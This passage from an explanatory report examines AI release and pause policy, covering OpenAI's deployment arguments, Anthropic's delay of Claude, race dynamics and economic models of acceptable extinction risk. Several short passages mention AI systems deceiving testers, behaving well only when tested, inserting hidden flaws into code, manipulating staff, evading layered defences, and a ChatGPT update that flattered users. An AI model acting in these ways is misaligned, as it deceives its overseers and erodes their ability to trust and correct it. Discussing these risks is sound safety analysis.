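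A third argument concerns participation. OpenAI held that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, and that people join the discussion more effectively once they have used the technology. ChatGPT clearly got people talking about AI, but the argument depends on familiarity leading to influence. People who tried ChatGPT in December had no more say than anyone else over whether OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. A developer could also have used demonstrations and published test results to show the public what its models do, though these would probably have reached and convinced fewer people.

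Finally, OpenAI argued that releasing a series of weaker systems avoids a sudden jump later. Altman wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which people first encounter powerful AI when it is already too powerful to allow for mistakes. According to the post, many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly. If companies held back while computers kept improving, the unused computing power would form a *compute overhang*, which a later discovery could suddenly put to use.

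This argument depends on the dangerous part of AI development being gradual. Altman wrote that even if the transition started slowly, its final stages would probably be fast, because AI might speed up its own development. If so, years of chatbot releases would not make the most important part gradual. Alexander objected that OpenAI's gradualism meant only that it would not develop everything in secret and then release it all at once. Many other plans also avoid that, including slower ones. The overhang argument is better because it gives a reason to advance now, not merely to avoid secrecy. But it holds only if progress today leaves less room for a jump later. Today's progress may also produce the discoveries and investment that cause that jump.

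Altman did accept that the balance could change, and said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if releases came to empower malicious actors, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race. The post did not describe what would count as evidence of this. OpenAI was a little more definite in its founding charter, where it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the promise but asked who would judge the odds and decide which projects were safety-conscious. Unless this is agreed in advance, a company can always conclude that the conditions have not been met.

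### Whether releasing a model speeds up competitors

The main objection to all four arguments is that a public release shows competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. The best-known case of a company acting on this worry is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reports that Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

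Amodei later said that the company had delayed for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. It gave up a considerable opportunity, since Claude might have had ChatGPT's success. In February 2026, on a podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He described the benefit by saying that "probably the world gained a few months". This modest claim fits the dates. If Claude was ready in the late summer of 2022, it would have come out about three months before ChatGPT.

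The delay also suggests that some safety research can be done without public release. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from studying its most capable models, which is a good reason to build such models and give researchers access to them. Anthropic gave researchers access to Claude for months without offering it to the public, though this would have taught it less about how the public might misuse the model.

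The releases that followed ChatGPT suggest that Anthropic was right to expect a race. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the next day. Claude and GPT-4 both came out on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. Google had already built comparable language models but had not offered them to the public as a chatbot, so ChatGPT probably sped up releases more than it revealed a technique. How much ChatGPT sped up the underlying research is harder to tell, because investment in AI was growing anyway and some other product might soon have had the same effect.

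*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, presents Anthropic's delay as a *costly signal*, an action that others can believe because whoever takes it has to sacrifice something. The paper, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (then on OpenAI's board), contrasts Anthropic's restraint with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have provoked. But the delay had a practical weakness as a message to competitors, because they could hardly match restraint they did not know about. Anthropic published its account of the decision on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude.

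Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the race, that careful companies should go faster so that careless ones do not win. In one version of the argument, as Alexander reconstructed it, careful companies that are two years ahead can slow down by two years at some point without losing the lead. They should save those years for when AI is nearly dangerous, because research on nearly dangerous systems will be more useful than research on chatbots. Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, and small start-ups had done the same with its image generator. The plan also requires companies to give up profits just when their products are most valuable. Safety researchers also told Alexander that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models.

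Katja Grace, who had surveyed AI researchers in 2022 about extreme risks, questioned the comparison of AI development to an arms race in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but no company or country wins if advanced AI escapes control. She compared the situation instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else might otherwise do so less carefully, but the sprint could still break the ice for everyone.

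Whether racing makes sense depends partly on how the rival responds. In an invented example, only the first dangerous system matters. If a careful company holds back, a careless rival builds that system first, with a 20% chance of disaster. If the careful company races, it has an even chance of building it first, but its system carries a 10% chance of disaster because it is hurrying. If the rival behaves as before, racing lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%. But if the competition makes the rival less careful and raises its risk to 35%, the total rises to 22.5%. In this example, racing is worse whenever it pushes the rival's risk above 30%. People who defend racing often treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, and the months after ChatGPT are evidence against that.

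### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use that time to write shared safety rules with independent experts, which outsiders would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI.

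The letter responded to Altman's suggestion, in his February post, that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now." They were asking for a pause in training, whereas the dispute over GPT-2 had been about release. A developer that holds back a finished model can still build a stronger one, but a pause in training would slow the race to build stronger models.

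No general pause followed. The letter was not binding, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI had just finished GPT-4, so a pause at that threshold would have stopped its next model while competitors could keep training until they reached GPT-4's level. Every company had reason to wait for the others to pause first, and although the letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, nobody had a system for verifying one.

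OpenAI's April post responded to some of the letter's concerns without mentioning it. OpenAI wrote that developers might sometimes need more than the six months spent on GPT-4, and it asked for effective governance worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This made restraint depend on rules that did not yet exist. Altman said at an event that month that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Not training GPT-5 might have given the signatories much of what they wanted from OpenAI, but the company had not committed to holding off, so competitors had no reason to slow down in return. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

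People who feared AI also disagreed about the letter. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the laboratories signed partly because the statement did not call for any specific action.

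The episode bears on OpenAI's argument about participation. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, the large public debate OpenAI had hoped for had begun, and many participants asked the companies to slow down. They had become informed enough to object but had no way to make any company comply.

### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) took a middle position between rapid public release and a general pause. It proposed that a developer should increase a model's exposure to the world only as evidence of its safety accumulates. It defined extreme risks as harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its first author, Toby Shevlane, had earlier interviewed OpenAI's staff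 about GPT-2.

In their procedure, the developer tests smaller or earlier models for warning signs before training, and delays or scales down the planned model if the results are bad enough. It keeps testing during and after training, and gives outside researchers and auditors access. If the results are reassuring, it releases the model on a small scale and watches what happens. That experience is further evidence that can justify a wider release. The developer keeps reviewing the decision and can restrict or withdraw the model at any time. The authors added that even *internal deployment*, when a developer's own staff use a model in their work, might require testing first, since a model that writes code for AI researchers could insert hidden flaws.

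The evidence comes from two kinds of test. One measures whether a model can do extreme harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by breaking into computer systems. The other, called an alignment evaluation, measures whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully. As a cautious starting point, the paper suggests that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user had access to it or that the model itself had bad aims. Such a model would need very strong safeguards against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

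Shevlane and colleagues accept the most convincing part of OpenAI's case, that no laboratory can anticipate everything that happens in real use, but they disagree with OpenAI about what should trigger a wider release. In April 2023 OpenAI described its own practice in terms similar to theirs, as a gradual release to a steadily broadening group. That description fits GPT-3's first year and a half, and roughly fits GPT-4, which OpenAI offered first to paying subscribers. It fits ChatGPT less well, because when a product gains a million users in five days, demand determines the size of the audience, and the developer has barely begun to examine what the first users did.

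The proposal also acknowledges a limit, which is that even a small, restricted release could be extremely dangerous if the model is sufficiently capable and badly aligned. Developers would then have to rely on tests alone, and tests miss things. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. And good results no longer mean much if developers train models until they pass a known set of tests.

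The authors also did not specify how much evidence should be required for a given level of exposure, a gap that OpenAI had also left with GPT-2. They suggested that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum testing period, and that companies should avoid promising customers or investors a firm release date. Even sharing test results could make competition worse. A model's dangerous abilities tend to grow along with its useful ones, so a laboratory that warns others about dangerous abilities also reveals how good its next product will be. The others may then spend less time on safety to catch up.

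## 2023 to 2026: calculations of how much catastrophic risk to accept

Neither OpenAI nor the researchers who criticised it had said what chance of catastrophe would be too high. From late 2023, economists and philosophers tried to calculate this. Their figures for acceptable risk range from almost zero to 97% and higher. Most of them assume a probability of catastrophe and ask whether the benefits would justify it, so they seldom argue about how dangerous AI is. Their figures differ mostly because they make different assumptions about welfare, death and the future.

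### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society has to decide how many years to run it. After T years, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) has risen from c₀ to c, and humanity has survived with probability S:

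c = c₀e^(gT)  and  S = e^(−δT)

where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c for ever. Society chooses T to make S × u(c) as large as possible. Here u is a *utility function*, a rule for converting consumption into welfare, and being dead counts as zero.

One more year of AI brings extra growth and an extra chance of losing everything. The two balance when

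v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. Society should then run it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How rich that is depends on the utility function, for which Jones uses a standard form:

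u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and Jones sets the constant ū so that v equals 6 today. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit. If consumption is measured in units of today's level, the average American's welfare is 6 and the limit is 7.

The results depend on this difference. With γ at 1, v is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after about two and a half years and a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's value of life,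 so society should not run the AI at all, even with γ at 1. Jones says that he made up both risk figures.

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs once, at launch, instead of every year. Jones uses the model to calculate the largest risk worth taking when the alternative is never launching.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
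| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% figure for infinite consumption is low because welfare can rise only from 6 to a ceiling of 7. That gain would justify a risk of one in seven, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of it anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Economists usually take γ to be above 1, and on that assumption no amount of wealth justifies much risk of extinction.

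The results change if AI also improves medicine. The last column assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling does not apply to extra years of life, because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. The benefits argument is therefore much stronger when it rests on longer lives rather than wealth, but anyone who makes it that way has to defend a medical forecast.

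Jones acknowledges two large omissions. His model does not let society wait until the AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than 10% of people certainly dying, because each person's odds of dying are the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

### Death during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the prospect of longer lives and includes the developer's option to wait. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, some people who could have been saved would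 die during a delay. If it could not have saved them, they would die whether or not the developer waited, and the comparison with surgery would fail.

His first calculation allows only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at risk x lengthens the average life if

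(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone has to choose between now and never, so the more useful calculation is about timing. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's answer is to wait 8.1 months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%. His formula amounts to a rule for when to stop waiting:

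risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r is the rate of safety progress (about 10.5%, the continuous equivalent of a tenth a year). At 18.6%, another year of research would take about two percentage points off the risk, and ordinary deaths would cost about as much.

Bostrom gets the 2.5% figure by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, as though people were as likely to die next year as in old age. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years, with a launch risk of about 6%. Eleven years is an overestimate, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be several years rather than eight months, a large difference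 for someone deciding whether to support a pause.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, though he notes that he concluded in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be right if they reduce existential risk. If future people count equally, a death during the delay is just as bad for the person who dies, but it barely changes how many people will live over the following millennia. The main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose this background risk is 0.1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, and a successful launch would end it. With the same 20% starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%.

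Jones found a case in which giving more weight to the future seems to justify accepting more risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, and in the limit to zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. But his model compares launching now with never launching. If the same medicine could arrive thirty years later and more safely, distant generations would lose almost nothing from the delay.

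Online commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out future people. One argued that this choice settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of life-years misses. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral view, not endorsing it as the whole, and that governments in practice spend little on the distant future. He added that while love for children favours waiting, people who love their elderly parents have a reason to hurry.

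The second objection is harder to answer. Even someone who counts only people now alive should count what they care about, and many of them care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that this belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

The same commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". But in the next line he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, which is close to Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom denied that his models support any particular policy.

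### When speed lowers the total risk

The background risk in the 29-year example is a reason to hurry, and for some dangers it can be decisive. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish *state risk*, the danger of living with technology that already exists, from *transition risk*, the danger of developing something new. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk every year they exist, while switching on an AI whose effects nobody knows poses a transition risk.

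Faster progress lowers state risk by shortening the time the world is exposed to it. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until it invents adequate defences. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster progress brings the defences in 10 years, the total is about 10%. Stopping altogether is the worst choice, because a constant risk that never ends eventually makes catastrophe certain. Faster progress may improve the odds of long-term survival even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

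For transition risk, by contrast, the two economists suppose that the yearly danger grows with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress doubles in speed, society makes the same advances in half the time, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total, since the same dangerous experiments happen sooner. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. A value above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when they overlap than when they follow one another. This is likely to be true of AI if developers need the results of one release to make the next one safe. The case for iterative deployment assumes that they do, so its defenders have a reason to worry about the speed of progress.

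Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their December 2025 abstract that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). Part of their argument is that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a well-run society spends more on safety as it grows. A passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that if overlapping experiments are more dangerous, there may be a best speed beyond which going faster adds risk, although that speed is above zero as long as any state risk exists.

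Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 working paper offers a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one for hurrying AI in particular. Its claim is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together, including defences, whereas a race to build stronger AI speeds up one technology. The economists also give an example in which safety policy improves with time rather than with technological progress. In that case, faster progress can turn a limited total risk into certain catastrophe, because dangerous inventions arrive before the rules that would have made them safe. Laws and international agreements often improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and some safety research may too.

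Their optimistic results also assume that a single planner sets policy well for everyone. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, doubted that countries would spend more on safety as they grew richer, because those that fear conquest may build dangerous technology however rich they are. The chatbot releases of early 2023 look more like that rivalry than like the choices of one prudent planner.

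### Whether safety measures make failure worse

Most people on both sides assume that making AI safer is at least harmless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain conditions it is not. They describe a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and the kind thing is to refuse. The philosophers apply this to AI in four premises:

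1. A serious AI failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle for anyone who finds the conclusion absurd and considers several ways to resolve it.

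An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect control gets harder with each step, while destruction takes no precision. They think using AI to strengthen the safeguards does not remove the problem, because even if safety usually stays ahead, one bad fluctuation late in the process could be disastrous.

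Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage. The authors don't object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, but they argue that harm is usually harder to reverse than to prevent, that death can't be reversed at all, and that good protection may encourage people to take greater risks.

A different reply is that people may learn from the first failure, or that AI may do so much good before it that the risk is worth taking. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the point about learning that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for the next. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious first failure would persuade people to stop climbing for good.

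The strength of the argument depends largely on whether failure is certain. Suppose that a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a first failure from 20% to 10%, and that a failure in year n kills n × 10,000 people and ends AI development. If development otherwise continues forever, the measure doubles expected deaths from 50,000 to 100,000, as the authors say. But if development stops after ten years even without a failure, the measure lowers expected deaths from about 34,000 to about 30,000, because it raises the chance of no failure at all from 11% to 35%. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that let development continue indefinitely, and has little force against a safeguard that stops it. The authors mention a ban on certain AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

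The argument is closer to Wildavsky's case for learning from small early failures than you would expect from its conclusion. But a developer who withholds a safeguard for this reason is choosing to let people be hurt now, in the belief that everyone else will learn from their suffering to be careful. A laboratory test that provokes the failure without hurting anyone would be a much better way to learn the same lesson.

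### Tolerable odds

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. He thinks that an AI company facing a similar choice has an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back. The benefits would be far greater than five minutes saved, but the company would be risking eight billion lives without knowing the odds or asking the people at risk.

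Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He considers a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from releasing a single model. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks is a lot for one product. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a figure he takes from Bostrom, raises the total to 10 billion. He treats neither number as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also thinks arguments about the far future are unnecessary when people now alive are in danger. By the same method, launching at 18.6% risk, as in Bostrom's example, means about 1.5 billion expected deaths. Bostrom would weigh those deaths against the much longer lives everyone else would have if the launch succeeded.

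The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is large.

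He also warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A risk tolerance for all AI development would have to be divided among all the companies and their models, and no company has proposed how to do that.

Industries that can kill many people at once set numerical limits on risk. Under US guidance, a failure that would bring down an airliner is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. This rate is higher than aviation's partly because the containment building around a reactor can keep a damaged core from releasing much radiation.

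A 2% tolerance for human extinction looks extraordinarily high compared with these figures, but applying the same limits to AI would not be strict enough. An AI system that ran all year at aviation's limit would have roughly a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophic failure. That is very safe for an airliner, but if the catastrophe were human extinction, it would mean about 70,000 expected deaths a year. AI would need a stricter limit than aviation's to give the same protection.

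The larger obstacle is measuring the risk. Engineers can't test an airliner for a billion hours, so they combine the known failure rates of its parts and check their methods against decades of accident records. AI developers have nothing comparable for a system that might deceive its testers or act in ways that nobody has thought of. If a company announced a limit of one in a million today, outsiders could not tell whether the company had met it. Limits can still be useful, though. In aviation and nuclear power, a manufacturer or operator must show that its design is safe enough before it gets permission to operate it, and Häggström wants the same burden of proof for AI.

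### The people exposed to the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on the question of who decides. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas AI developers decide for everyone, as one of his online critics pointed out. Bostrom answered that it is still useful to analyse the choice, whoever ought to make it, and that the people who do make it may not be the most legitimate ones. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't give any company the authority to act on the result.

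Asking everyone for consent is not practical either. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent in the medical sense means that anyone can refuse. If each of eight billion people had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, including the kinds that have made people richer and healthier. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a leading issue and voters know enough to judge it, but he sees neither condition being met.

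A collective decision is also the only way to handle the conflicts of interest in the calculations. In Jones's model, poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people. Bostrom adds that people who are old or seriously ill have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. A healthy 25-year-old and a dying 80-year-old can agree on every probability and still want different launch dates. The models average their interests, but that does not mean either person has consented.

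Häggström cites press reports on polling of Americans from 2023 and of Britons from 2025, and reads them as showing a "silent majority" in the West for slowing the race to superintelligence. Such polls are weak evidence of how much risk people would accept, because respondents rarely have to weigh a chance of extinction against a chance of centuries of good health, and they give up nothing by favouring caution. Western polls are also little guide to opinion in poorer countries, where Jones's reasoning suggests that people might choose differently. But a company that takes its large number of users as permission has even weaker evidence. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still object to the development of its successors, and polls of this kind suggest that many people do.

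### How the assumptions change the answer

The table below changes one assumption at a time in Bostrom's example with a 20% starting risk to show how much each one matters. The rows on today's death rate and on future generations repeat calculations from earlier in this section, and the other rows are Bostrom's.

| Assumption | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|
| Basic case: safety research removes 10% of the risk each year | 8.1 months |
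| Benefits lose 3% of their value for each year in the future | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None |
| The same again, and each extra year of life adds less than the one before | 1.1 years |
| Basic case, with people dying at today's rate of 0.8% a year | About 11 years |
| Future generations count, with a 0.1% yearly background risk | About 29 years |
| Basic case, but research removes only 1% of the risk each year | None |
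| Basic case, but research removes 50% of the risk each year | 2.6 years |

Discounting the future favours delay in the second row because it shrinks the value of living for centuries, while the danger of dying at launch is immediate. If life after launch is also much better, discounting instead favours launching sooner. The result depends most on whether future people count. Evidence cannot settle that question, and well-informed people may never agree about it.

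Evidence can help to estimate the rate of safety progress. If waiting did nothing to reduce the risk, even someone who counted every future generation should launch at once in this model, because each year of delay would add background danger without making the launch safer. Advocates of delay therefore have to say what people would do with the time, and critics who call delay pointless ought to defend that factual claim about safety research.

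Bostrom expects time to be most useful once a developer has built a system capable enough to be dangerous but has not yet released it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He supposes that safety work would remove risk at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next twelve months, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months and reduces it to roughly 10%. He therefore recommends building such a system quickly and deploying it slowly. This is a more careful version of the plan, already popular in 2023, to save the pause for when AI is nearly dangerous.

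The rates are guesses, and Häggström identifies a weakness in the plan. A company has to let its staff use a finished system to test it, and a system that is good at manipulating people could begin by manipulating them. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong: development may move to less careful companies or countries, a compute overhang may build up, or a temporary ban may become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because no new authority has to enforce it and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he also estimates that any lead is now only a few months. His example calls for a 16-month pause, which the leading company could not complete unless its competitors agreed to stop as well.

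## 2025: OpenAI restates its case and a faulty ChatGPT update tests it

Bostrom wants researchers to study a finished system before many people can use it. OpenAI still held that some lessons come only from public use. It made that case most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. Less than two months later, it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

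### The argument of March 2025

OpenAI did not number its premises, but its argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI progress is continuous. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and nothing will leap overnight from solving toy problems to changing the world.
2. When progress is continuous, what developers learn from one system helps them make the next one safe.
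3. Developers cannot learn enough from theory and laboratory experiments, so they also have to see how their systems behave in real use.
4. Therefore deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The conclusion also requires that the harm people suffer while developers learn be smaller than the harm the lessons prevent. OpenAI comes closest to saying this when it welcomes AI's steady growth because people meet "incrementally better capabilities" each time. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its new dangers should be small too. That may be true of most releases, but someone has to check each one.

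OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that happened, developers could practice for it only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, and the company said this was why it had been so careful with GPT-2. It thought people disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

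In the statement, OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models, or from models trained in a different way, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also concedes that some future model may be too risky to release widely. OpenAI would probably test such a model in a secure setting. It might offer the model only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself.

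These concessions are substantial because they make the whole argument conditional. How much they would restrain OpenAI depends on who decides that the conditions no longer hold, and on what evidence. OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses for testing models before release, for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the statement sets no threshold for other harms.

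### Objections to the argument

Brundage, who had defended the company's caution over GPT-2, praised most of the statement but disliked what its GPT-2 passage implied about the burden of proof. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the passage seemed to treat concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

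OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but its statement does say that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is close to what Brundage wanted. He was objecting to the overall message of one passage, which OpenAI appears to have reworded. The version that Mowshowitz copied into his critique says that expecting a jump leads to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", meaning the power of today's systems. The later version calls the caution "outsized" and describes it as a source of safety lessons. The new wording is milder but still presents the caution as the product of a mistaken theory.

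Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin or mixed. Suppose a few employees suspect that a new model has a fault that none of the tests measures. If the people who want to release it must first disprove the suspicion, the company delays the release, but if the doubters must prove they are right, the release goes ahead. OpenAI's statement does not specify which rule applies.

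Mowshowitz agreed that, for the time being and with proper precautions, making models available was helpful on balance. But he denied that the consequences of AI must grow smoothly just because its abilities do. He argued that AI can improve steadily and still reach a point where old safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat. He thought several of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, had plausibly passed such points already.

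This can happen, for example, when a dangerous project has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the project in about 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Between 90% and 99%, the success rate per step rises by only a tenth, but a developer who had been relying on the model to fail has lost that protection. OpenAI could answer that a developer who measured the single steps would anticipate the change. That seems right for a project whose steps are known, but such measurements help less with a danger that nobody has broken into steps.

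Mowshowitz also worried that if AI abilities grow exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm so as not to act too early will act too late. He therefore thought iterative deployment was a good policy only for a company that also used it to judge when to stop. He would allow a company to move faster with a model it keeps on its own computers, because the company then has better options if something goes wrong.

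Mowshowitz also doubts OpenAI's layers of protection. The company compares its approach to aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers stack several defences so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose safety training fails in 10% of cases, and each of four further defences, such as testing and monitoring, misses 10% of the failures that reach it. If the defences fail independently, a failure gets past all of them in one case in 100,000. But Mowshowitz expects a model capable enough to get around one defence to get around most of the others. He suggests counting the four further defences as at most one, which in this example means a failure gets through in at least one case in 100.

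He also suspected that iterative deployment was "primarily a business case" that for now coincided with the safety case. If so, the real test of the policy would come when the two conflicted.

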